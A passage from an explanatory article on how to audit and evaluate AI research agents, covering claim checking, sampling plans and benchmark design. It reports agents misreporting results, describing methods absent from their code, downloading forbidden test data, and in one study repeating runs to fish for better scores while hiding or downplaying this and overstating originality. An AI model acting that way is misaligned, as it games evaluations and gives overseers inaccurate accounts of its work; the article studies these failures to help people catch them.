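| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

Google's researchers built the winning system, designed the audit and adapted the other systems to the tasks, so the ranking may be biased toward their own system. The individual failures are more informative than the ranking. The researchers say the AI Scientist's results on task rules and methods are not comparable because it was poorly suited to these problems.

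Four of the AI Scientist's papers contained misattributed scores, so the problem isn't limited to *Into the Unknown*. In one, the system's submitted solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, the score of another version from a later experiment. The model that wrote the paper had received summaries from every stage and took the wrong number.

A correct score doesn't guarantee a correct description. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within 3 percent of the rerun's score, but described an algorithm that wasn't in the code. The agent that wrote the paper had never seen the code's logic.

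ScientistOne had one failure of this type. Its paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a language model, but the code was a simple routing method with no language model. The claim verifier missed the mismatch. Google's announcement uses the same phrase as an example of the baseline systems' exaggerations.

### Whether the records help people find errors

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful a detailed record is for finding mistakes. The system saves a checkpoint after every action, and an "audit agent" can search the checkpoints, answer a scientist's questions and rerun analyses.

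They took 50 claims from one of the system's projects and altered 25 to make the results look better. An auditor using GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the record and 0.268 when it had only the report. Auditors did worse with records from other systems, including Kosmos's notebooks, partly because the evidence was harder to find. Only three of six audits of the Kosmos record caught a change from 44.3 to 58.7 percent, because the summary the auditors found referred to another file for the true value.

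In a second test, eight people had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had the paper and code found one error in total. The four who also had the checkpoints and an audit agent found an average of 3.5 each. The difference is large, but the groups were tiny, and the test doesn't show how much the checkpoints and the agent each contributed because the second group had both.

The record also proved useful in a real case. An audit agent discovered that the system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of round five, blocked further downloads and continued from there. Without the checkpoints, they might have had to discard the whole project.

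Other researchers have proposed simpler records. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) recommends giving each claim, table, log and code version a permanent identifier and explicitly linking claims to evidence. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) packages the records of a research session so others can open them. *RIDAR* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the record while the agent is still working and lists the lines that produced each reported number. If the monitor finds no such lines, the agent can still run the missing experiment.

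A record is of little use if nobody checks its contents. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes a system that rejects any claim not backed by a saved file. In its tests, the rate of false claims fell from 100 percent with no checks to zero with two checks. But Yang and colleagues point out that the system checks only that the file exists, so the file could still contain the wrong result. *Beyond the Text* (2026) introduces ReAgent, which goes further by reading and running the code to see whether it does what the paper describes.

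### What a complete record can't show

A reported number can match the agent's log and still be wrong. Yang and colleagues give an example from one of their own agents' runs. A script calculated the average error for each segment of a dataset, but divided by the size of the whole dataset instead of the segment. The code ran normally and wrote the wrong values to the log, and the report matched the log.

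Yang and colleagues tested ways of catching such errors on 16 research projects, seven of which had a serious defect. Their automatic rules, which compare numbers with logs and look for suspicious code, blocked five of the seven, one of them for an unrelated reason. The rules missed the wrong formula and a conclusion that went beyond the results, and they also blocked two sound projects. OpenAI's Codex, reading the same files, caught all seven defects without a false alarm. Claude Sonnet missed the formula in all six attempts. The test was small, and Yang and colleagues had developed the rules on the same projects, but it suggests that checking the calculations requires a reviewer that understands them.

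ScientistOne's audit includes a subtler example from a task to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it faster. In one run, the system's code moved values into the wrong columns, which raised the score but damaged the table. The scoring program counted rows and characters and did not detect the damage. Only one of five model judges flagged the problem, so the audit recorded the resulting paper as one of 15 that followed the rules. The paper's score was also among the 12 that the audit reproduced, because the fault was in the scoring and rerunning the code gave the same number.

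The record may also be unreliable if the agent can edit it. An agent could write its plan after seeing the results and backdate it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't rule this out unless someone stores a copy elsewhere before the experiment. Google's read-only scores are safer in this respect, but they cover only part of the work.

Finally, a log records only what the agent did, so a reader can't tell from it whether a missing comparison would have changed the conclusion. An AI reviewer gave ScientistOne's papers an average of 2.3 out of 4 for soundness, and one of its most frequent complaints was that they lacked comparisons with published methods. Meng and colleagues also note that their tasks came with programs that score a solution automatically. In biology or materials science, the evidence may include laboratory procedures that can't be rerun on a computer, and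 the team has not yet built checks for those.

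## Choosing which claims a person should check

Automatic checks of citations and numbers can settle some claims, but a person has to judge the rest. There are usually too many to check in a few spare hours, so a scientist has to choose among them. Each run of Kosmos, the data-analysis agent described earlier, produces three or four accounts of a discovery, each with about 25 claims. Mitchener and colleagues, who built Kosmos, acknowledge that no automatic method can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

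### What checking costs

In a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues found that AI saved scientists nearly seven hours a week. This average covers only the scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89 percent of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output. For 46 percent, it was more than a quarter, or more than an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours. These are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey used online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users.

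The work needed to check a claim also depends on the field. Codreanu calls this work a "verification tax" in an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the highest share of the time they saved on it. A mathematician can check a result by reading a proof, but a biologist may have to run an experiment. Codreanu doesn't expect better models to eliminate this work entirely, because replication and clinical testing are part of how science works.

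An hour and 45 minutes, a quarter of the saved time, would be enough to check about four claims. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert time to label the 944 claims in their *DeepFact* benchmark, including later rounds in which experts reconsidered some of them. That is at least 25 minutes per claim. In a pilot study, the annotators' attention declined over long sessions, and they were slower and less accurate even on a topic close to their own. It therefore makes sense to check the most important claims first, and to give each one to somebody who works on that exact subject.

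Interviews suggest that scientists already do much of this checking. Ai2, a research institute that builds AI tools for science, interviewed 17 scientists by November 2026 for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. Several compared AI answers with the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle mistakes, and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured idea. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) notes that all 17 work in the United States and that Ai2 doesn't present the interviews as a survey of scientific opinion. *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), another interview study, found that AI had shifted effort from finding papers to verifying them. One participant had seen so many invented sources that they stopped using AI to find literature.

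### A procedure for limited hours

A scientist can get more out of a few hours by planning the checks in advance:

1. Set the error rate you can tolerate, the number of claims you will check, and what you will do if some of them fail.
2. Rank the claims by how much the conclusion depends on them.
3. Check every claim near the top of the ranking.
4. Sort the remaining claims into those from the literature, those from data analysis, and interpretations.
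5. Draw a random sample within each type and check it.
6. Follow the plan from step 1.

The plan comes first because it is hard to know when to stop checking. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, who points out that people usually know when something they are creating is finished. Someone looking for errors doesn't know whether there are any, or where. Without a rule, it is tempting to stop as soon as the results look good.

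Claims can be ranked by whether the report's conclusion would change if they were false. For example, the tomato report might recommend the bacterium to farmers with salty land. That recommendation would lose its main support if Marek's 30 percent gain came from ordinary soil, but it would be unaffected if the report gave the wrong year for the bacterium's discovery. A report with 100 claims might have only six that would change its conclusion if they were false.

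How to check a claim depends on its type. For a claim from the literature, the checker opens the source and looks for the passage that supports it. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, two people did this for 100 claims and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. A scientist could hand this work to a colleague with some knowledge of the field.

A person can check a claim from data analysis by rerunning the code or, better, by testing the claim on other data. Mitchener and colleagues did both for a finding about ageing neurons by having their data-analysis agent test it repeatedly. All five runs on the original data supported the finding, as did all five on another group's mouse data and four of five on human data. The results from the new datasets are useful evidence, but the repeat runs on the original data are weaker because the same agent could make the same mistake five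 times.

Interpretations take the most judgement to check, because the checker has to consider what else could explain the evidence. One example is Kosmos's claim that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides.

The draw in step 5 should use random numbers. If scientists pick claims that look suspicious, they will find more errors, but they can't estimate the error rate for the rest of the report. Huang and colleagues' sample of important and risky claims has this limitation, though it was a good way to use their experts' time.

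Checking claims also can't show what a report left out. Ai2 notes that scientists may need to know which sources an agent omitted, and to find out, they have to test the search.

### Accuracy by type: the Kosmos study

Sorting claims by type is useful because some types fail much more often than others. Mitchener and colleagues measured this in November 2025 by asking scientists with the relevant expertise to mark 102 statements from three Kosmos reports as supported or refuted. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The study therefore tested whether the statements were true, not whether Kosmos's citations supported them.

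The table breaks down the overall accuracy of 79.4 percent mentioned earlier. The counts follow from the published percentages. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the usual formula.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
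| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

Interpretations made up 19 percent of the statements but 38 percent of the errors (8 of 21). With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy could be from about a third to three quarters. Still, a gap in accuracy this wide between interpretations and the other statements would rarely arise by chance.

Some of the gap is expected, because an interpretation combines other findings. If it depends on one data result and one paper, and each is right as often as in the table, both are right 0.855 × 0.821 = 70 percent of the time. Mistakes in the reasoning would lower that figure further. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and evaluators said it makes claims that are too strong.

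The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest. They were calculated as if the statements were independent, but statements from the same report can share a mistake, and there were only three reports. Edison Scientific, which developed Kosmos, also ran the study and chose the reports. When evaluators first answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again, which is help an ordinary reader doesn't get. The study is also a year old and covers one system, so the ranking of the types is more likely than the percentages to apply to other agents.

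Even so, the percentages show how much the choice of claims matters. Suppose a report has 100 claims in the same proportions as the study, and a scientist has time for 30 checks:

| Plan | Data analysis | Literature | Interpretation | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of each type | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Every interpretation first | 7 | 4 | 19 | 10 |

This assumes that the scientist recognises every error and that all checks take equally long. Interpretations probably take longer to check, which would reduce the advantage. But software can help much more with the other two types than with interpretations.

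### How many claims to sample

If a share p of all claims are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 5 percent and 59 claims, this is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. A report with an error rate of 5 percent or more would therefore pass a check of 59 claims less than 5 percent of the time. If a scientist checks 59 random claims and finds no errors, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 5 percent. Smaller samples say much less:

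| Claims checked, with no errors | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

A quick way to approximate these figures is to divide 3 by the number of claims checked.

The 59 checks needed for a 5 percent limit would take about 25 hours at 25 minutes each, or 14 weeks for someone who spends an hour and 45 minutes a week on checking. That is unrealistic for most reports, though it may well be justified for a treatment guideline. A scientist who only wants to know what to read next could accept a limit of 26 percent and check ten claims.

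The formula assumes a very large number of claims. In a report with 100 claims, a sample of 45 with no errors is enough to rule out five or more errors in the report at the same confidence, because the sample covers nearly half the claims.

To get a limit for each type separately, the scientist needs a full sample of each type. To estimate the overall error rate from unequal samples, they have to weight each type by its share of the report. Suppose that ten checks of each type find one error in the data claims, one in the literature claims and four in the interpretations. The raw rate is 6 out of 30, or 20 percent. But if interpretations make up only 19 percent of the report, with 54 percent data claims and 27 percent literature claims, the estimate is

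0.54 × 0.10 + 0.27 × 0.10 + 0.19 × 0.40 ≈ 16 percent

The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every error, but real checkers miss some. The specialists in *DeepFact* missed at least 33 of 120 planted errors, so they caught at most 73 percent. If a checker with that detection rate finds no errors in a sample of 59 claims, we can conclude only that the error rate is below about 5 / 0.73 ≈ 7 percent.

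A low error rate doesn't mean that the whole report is right. If a report has 40 independent claims and each has a 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all 40 are correct is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13 percent

For a 95 percent chance that all 40 claims are correct, each would need to be about 99.9 percent reliable. Errors often come in groups, for example when an agent misreads one paper and cites it five times. This raises the chance of a completely correct report somewhat above 13 percent, but it also means that a report with one error is likely to have others.

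A conclusion rarely depends on all 40 claims. If it depends on three, the chance that all three are right is 0.95³ ≈ 86 percent, and the scientist can raise that chance by checking them. A random sample would probably miss these claims, so the scientist checks the most important ones individually.

### What to do when a claim fails

If a conclusion depends on a claim that turns out to be false, the scientist should withdraw or rewrite the conclusion before checking anything else, because confirming minor claims can't make up for the false one.

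If a sampled claim fails, the next step is to look for related errors. Each Kosmos account draws its 25 or so claims from eight or nine agent runs, so a faulty notebook could affect about three claims. A misread paper can affect every sentence that cites it.

If 4 of 20 sampled claims are wrong in a report with 100 claims, about 16 of the 80 unchecked claims are probably wrong too, so correcting only the errors in the sample isn't enough. The scientist can check every claim of the same type as the wrong ones, or send the report back to the agent. After a revision, they need to draw a new sample, since the agent may have fixed only the errors they pointed out.

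Sampling until the result looks acceptable makes a bad report more likely to pass. A plan that allows one error needs 93 checks to support the same 5 percent limit, and a plan that allows two needs 124. Suppose a scientist plans 59 checks, which allows no errors, then finds one and decides to continue to 93. A report with a 5 percent error rate now has two ways to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from about 5 to 7.5 percent. The scientist can avoid this by choosing the number of allowed errors before starting.

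A lack of traceable evidence is a good reason to check a claim but not enough to count it as an error, because many such claims are correct. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an automated audit that could not verify 198 records of claims by AI scientists. GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely and found support for 135 of the records, judged that 35 had drifted from the evidence, and left 28 unresolved. When people reviewed 20 selected records, they kept only 14 of the automatic labels.

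### Why citations make people too trusting

Citations can also make people less careful. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot any questions they liked and rated their trust in the answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The citations were relevant web pages for some participants and random links taken from earlier participants' questions for others.

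In a March 2024 experiment, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, although they trusted relevant links more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8 percent. They had less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because they already doubted them. The participants were members of the public reading short answers, so scientists reading a report in their own field may be more careful.

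*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who verified the sources became better at judging when they could rely on an AI answer, but some still relied on wrong answers.

Hiding the agent's evidence, as in the Kosmos study, is one way to guard against this, but *DeepFact* suggests that seeing it can help. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden test claims rose from 60.8 to 80.4 percent in the first round where they compared an agent's argument with their own. That round also took about half as much time per claim as the original labelling, though the specialists already knew the reports by then.

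The two findings are compatible because the specialists recorded their verdicts before they saw the agent's. A scientist can also judge a claim first, then read the agent's evidence and change the verdict only if that evidence is better. This takes longer, so it's most worthwhile for the claims at the top of the ranking.

A similar habit works for numbers. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes scientists comparing a result with what they expect from their knowledge of the data. It suggests training younger scientists to do this by showing them what experienced colleagues look for in an output. Writing down a rough expected value before opening the results would make it harder to adjust the expectation to fit them.

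### Who answers for the result

If a published claim turns out to be wrong, a person has to answer for it. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. The scientists who use agents have to oversee the agents' work carefully, disclose what the agents did, and answer questions from other scientists and the public. Ai2 likewise holds that scientists remain responsible for how an agent carries out a task they delegate to it.

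An agent like Kosmos goes through more code and papers in a single run than any scientist can inspect. But scientists can decide what to publish, so if they haven't had time to check an interpretation, they can leave it out or label it as an unchecked suggestion from the agent.

Researchers can also tell readers what they checked. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* recommends that programming tools show whether the code ran and whether anyone compared the output with known values. A paper could similarly list the claims its authors checked individually, the size of the random sample, the number of errors they found and the name of each checker. Readers could then judge how much checking supports the conclusion and would know whom to ask about it.

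Scientists also need enough expertise to do the checking. Liao and colleagues found that, within the same kind of task, scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output more often when the request required more scientific expertise. An early-career biologist told Ai2 that they limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach to future students. Someone who has never done an analysis by hand will find it harder to notice when an agent has done it wrong.

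## What different evaluations of scientific assistants measure

A research agent's published scores can seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. In an October 2026 study that compared numerical results with known answers, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. *Into the Unknown*, from the same month, checked whole papers against a list of scientists' requirements, and none of the 15 papers GPT-6 Astra wrote met all of them.

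What a score can establish depends mostly on what the evaluators compare the output with:

| Compared with | What the evaluators grade | What a good score can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer key | The final answer | The agent can solve well-defined problems of this kind | Whether the reasoning is sound, and whether the agent could have found the problem itself |
| An expert rubric | A report, item by item | The report covers what experts expect | Anything the experts didn't list |
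| Work that people have already done | Code, data files and results | The agent can carry out a known analysis | Whether it can decide which analysis to do |
| Peer reviewers' standards | A finished paper | The paper convinces referees | Faults in the code, and papers that nobody submitted |
| The original authors' knowledge of the question | A paper on their own unpublished question | The agent made progress on that question | Performance on other questions, since the samples are tiny |
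| A hidden human method | The improvement over a starting point | The agent can match a particular discovery | Useful ideas that don't raise the chosen score |
| A laboratory result | A prediction | The prediction holds under the conditions of the experiment | How many other predictions failed |

### Answer keys

Specialists contributed the problems for the physics test in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). The problems had to relate to current research, and their answers had to be easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature. Contributors often adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem is to calculate the Page time, a quantity from the theory of black holes, in four dimensions. A published paper gives the calculation in five dimensions. A physicist who worked on that paper needed about a day to adapt it. Other experts would have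 needed several days without AI.

Each agent attempted all 50 problems twice, once with web search and once without:

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. With web search, it missed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either.

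Each agent ran only once, so small differences mean little. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, plus three more. If the two were equally good, the three problems they differed on would still all go to the same agent a quarter of the time. The gap between Astra and GLM is far too large to be due to chance.

A specialist would have easily spotted some of the weaker agents' mistakes. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM found the published paper and used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. Opus made a subtler mistake of the same kind on another problem when it took its starting data from a paper instead of using the data specified in the question.

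Checking an agent's answers against a key doesn't show whether its reasoning was sound. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The best scored above 95 percent, but models sometimes reached a correct answer through reasoning that didn't support it. This matters a great deal if the derivation is going into a paper, though it may not matter to someone who needs only the number.

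Tests of literature knowledge often have answer keys too. LitQA2 consists of multiple-choice questions about scientific papers, and a model can sometimes guess the right answer. Ai2's *Literature Understanding Benchmarks* describes a variant that uses the same questions but scores agents on how well they rank the papers likely to contain the answer, so guessing the answer doesn't help. Neither version tests whether an agent can write a fair summary of papers that disagree.

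### Mistakes in the key

Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the contributors' solutions, and Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions.

Errors in the test itself seem to be common in physics benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine answers marked wrong on six widely used benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the model for only 4 of 152 cases. The others came from faulty questions, answer keys or grading software. One question was about the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the key's √6P/18, but the grading program gave it no credit.

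GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose sharply after the corrections:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Score before | Questions after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 47.3% | 116 | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 49 | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 54 | 87.5% |

The three increases don't all mean the same thing. On CMT-Benchmark, the average number of questions answered correctly rose from about 31 to 43, mostly because the physicists repaired the questions and the answer key. On HLE-Physics, that number fell from about 96 to 91, so the score rose because 86 questions were removed. The physicists examined only questions that the model failed on every attempt. A flawed question would have stayed in if the model's answer was marked correct even once, so the corrected score is probably somewhat too high. For CritPt, the physicists had no access to the official solutions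 and worked out their own.

A low score on an older physics benchmark is weak evidence that a model is bad at physics unless someone has examined the failures.

### Rubrics for literature reports

A literature report has no single right answer, so evaluators often grade it against a list of expert requirements. *DEER* has 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields and a 101-item rubric, which a panel of experts derived from 80 existing standards for scientific and professional reports. A model judge applies the same items to every report. The judge also receives a specialist's notes on what an adequate report for each task should contain, because a general model may not detect that a crucial theory is missing.

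*DEER* also checks claims that have no citation of their own. A model identifies the earlier sentences a claim depends on and checks the claim against the sources cited in those sentences. Checking up to 20 claims from the same source together improved accuracy and cut the cost by 72 percent. In *DeepFact*, however, checking claims in groups of ten lowered accuracy, possibly because the claims in each *DEER* group share a source, so the model has to read only one document.

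The published scores cover models from late 2025. They are still useful for showing what an average can hide. Here are some of the results for GPT-5 with extended reasoning:

| | Format and style | Soundness of analysis | Integrity of information | Average of all seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without web search | 8.06 | 6.18 | 2.11 | 5.88 |
| With web search | 8.15 | 6.08 | 5.63 | 6.67 |

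Web search more than doubled the score for information integrity but raised the average score by less than a point. It did not improve the analysis. A reader who saw only the averages might think the reports written with and without search were about equally trustworthy.

Another approach is to compare a report with an expert's. ScholarQABench tests answers to questions about the scientific literature. Its developers introduced it with OpenScholar, an open-source system that searches 45 million open-access papers and criticises its own drafts. According to Nature Asia's February press release, *Computer science* (2026), OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than experts' answers 50 to 70 percent of the time, and its citations were about as accurate.

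The same study found that GPT-4o made up citations 78 to 90 percent of the time. People still quote this figure, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the figure is weak evidence about agents that look up their sources. DeepTRACE and FACT, the citation tests described earlier, provide better evidence about those agents. Helpfulness also differs from accuracy. A long, well-organised answer can be more helpful than an expert's short one and still contain a mistake that the expert would have avoided.

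### Repeating what people have done

Other evaluations use work that scientists have already finished. Lee and colleagues describe PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate a machine learning paper from scratch. Graders use a rubric that the paper's authors helped write, and an agent can earn partial credit. A high score shows that an agent can turn a description into working experiments. The agent doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth doing, because the paper already describes them.

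Edison Scientific's BixBench3 does something similar for biology. The agent receives the raw data from a published study and must build the analysis itself. Software compares the agent's output, such as a table of which genes were more active, with the study's. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the top score, 0.523, at an average cost of about $59. A sound analysis may still not match the study, since two competent biologists can process the same data differently and the original study may contain errors.

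Scientists contributed 70 workflows from their own research to Terminal-Bench-Science, each with a solution and automatic tests. When the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 30 percent. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page now lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3 percent, both models from September 2026. Scores have risen so quickly that an old one is almost useless for choosing an agent.

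Suites combine many tests in one score. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) covers finding papers, writing long answers from the literature and other parts of research. It evaluated 57 agents and gave them a shared set of search tools, so that an agent couldn't come first simply because it had a better search engine. In the launch results from Ai2, the institute's own agent, Asta v0, led with 53.0 percent, and a simple agent running on GPT-5 followed with 43.3 percent. These scores predate all the models in the physics table above.

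Only 18 of the agents could attempt every part of AstaBench. A specialised literature agent may therefore be missing from the overall ranking and still be the best choice for a literature review, so the individual tests are a better guide for someone who needs an agent for one job.

### Peer review

In The AI Scientist's workshop test, three of the 43 submissions came from an AI system. The reviewers knew that some did, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45 percent, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two fell short of acceptance.

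Lu and colleagues picked the three papers from a larger batch after checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and that the formatting was right. Nobody edited the papers, but checking the code is a substantial contribution because referees can't do it from a PDF. The result therefore applies to the AI Scientist plus a team of experts who discard its failures.

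If each of three papers had the workshop's average 70 percent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one would get in is

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97 percent

Even if each of the three papers had only a 30 percent chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted about 66 percent of the time. One success in three is what we would expect from papers somewhat below the workshop's average. Lu and colleagues reached a similar view when they reviewed the papers themselves. They judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32 percent of submissions.

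Peer review is also an inconsistent measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that when two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. Papers are now cheap to produce, so a developer could submit fifty and announce only the two that were accepted. Lu and colleagues reported all three of their submissions. An announcement of an accepted AI paper means little unless it states how many papers were submitted and how people chose them.

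### Judgement by the original authors

Kirgis and colleagues propose an alternative they call a shadow evaluation. They find a good paper that isn't public yet, so the agent can't look up the answer. They then give the agent the same research question and have the paper's authors grade what it writes. The authors have spent months on the question, so they are much harder to impress with a plausible manuscript than a referee with a few hours.

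They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, giving Claude Opus 4.8 full web access and the time and budget mentioned in the revision section. The authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which meant rejection.

One question was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data that a model for tables has seen. The agent tried six statistics based on the model's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that the internal workings offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" because there are many statistics the agent hadn't tried.

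Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents read the literature well and came up with hypotheses close to the authors' own first ideas. The agents also debugged their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. Instead, the agents showed poor judgement about what to try and for how long. In one run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5.

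Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that the papers came from an AI, and they may have preferred their own approach. I would worry more about this bias if the papers had been borderline. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent system went wrong in much the same ways.

### A hidden human method

Epoch AI's test produces a score without relying on graders' opinions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked each to invent a better way of training language models. The benchmark was a recent method developed by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or could use the internet.

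On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and with equal training time it achieved 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Both models also presented their methods as more original than they were. Neither write-up made clear how little the model had achieved, so the researchers had to check every result to find out.

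Kirgis and colleagues looked for the same sort of behaviour and found none of significance. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The results may differ because Epoch's agents were trying to raise a number rather than answer a question, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents were. The models also differed, so this is only a guess.

The design gives an agent no credit for an interesting discovery that doesn't raise the chosen score. The test also covers only one human method, which may have been unusually hard or easy to find.

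### Laboratory confirmation

In biology, a prediction can fail even when every citation is correct and all the code runs. Robin, FutureHouse's co-scientist, suggested that ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. When people tested the drug on retinal cells in a laboratory, it improved the cells' ability to clear debris, as Robin had proposed.

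This is stronger evidence than a good review, because the cells' response didn't depend on how convincingly Robin had written up the idea. But the evidence comes from cells in a dish, and it would take a clinical trial to show whether the drug helps patients. We also can't work out how often Robin is right from a single confirmed prediction. We would need the results for all the predictions that people tested, including the failures.

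Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so some evaluators compare agents with past laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics projects. The agent gets everything the laboratory knew at the time and has to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't used it.

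The criteria come from what the laboratory actually did. A better experiment that nobody thought of would score badly.

### Why 98 percent on calculations can produce no acceptable paper

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Astra met 83.6 percent of the individual research conditions in *Into the Unknown*, which sounds respectable. But a paper passed only if it met every one. Suppose that a paper has 20 conditions and that each is an independent test. The chance of meeting all of them is

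0.836²⁰ ≈ 3 percent

At that rate, an agent that wrote 15 papers would probably have none that passed. If an agent was right 98 percent of the time on each condition, about 67 percent of its papers would pass (0.98²⁰). So the strict rule explains some of the contrast, and Astra's lower success rate on each condition explains the rest. Real conditions aren't independent, which would change these figures but not the general point.

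The success rate is lower because the tasks are different. Chandra and colleagues describe theoretical physics as a sequence of constructing a theory, asking a good question about it, and turning the question into a calculation. Their problems begin after these steps, when somebody has already decided what to calculate and made sure that an answer exists. An agent writing a paper has to decide which experiments would answer the question, notice when an approach isn't working, and judge when it has enough evidence. Kirgis and colleagues' agents and those in *LabBench* had trouble with these decisions.

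In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are also poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, the agents focus on details that physicists find dull. The team says it can't quantify this and that others may have had different experiences.

A 98 percent score is still very useful to a physicist who already knows which calculation to do.

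### Leaked answers

A test can't measure what an agent can work out if the agent has already seen the answers. The section on searching described how agents find answers online during a test. They can also learn the answers in training, which turning off web search doesn't prevent.

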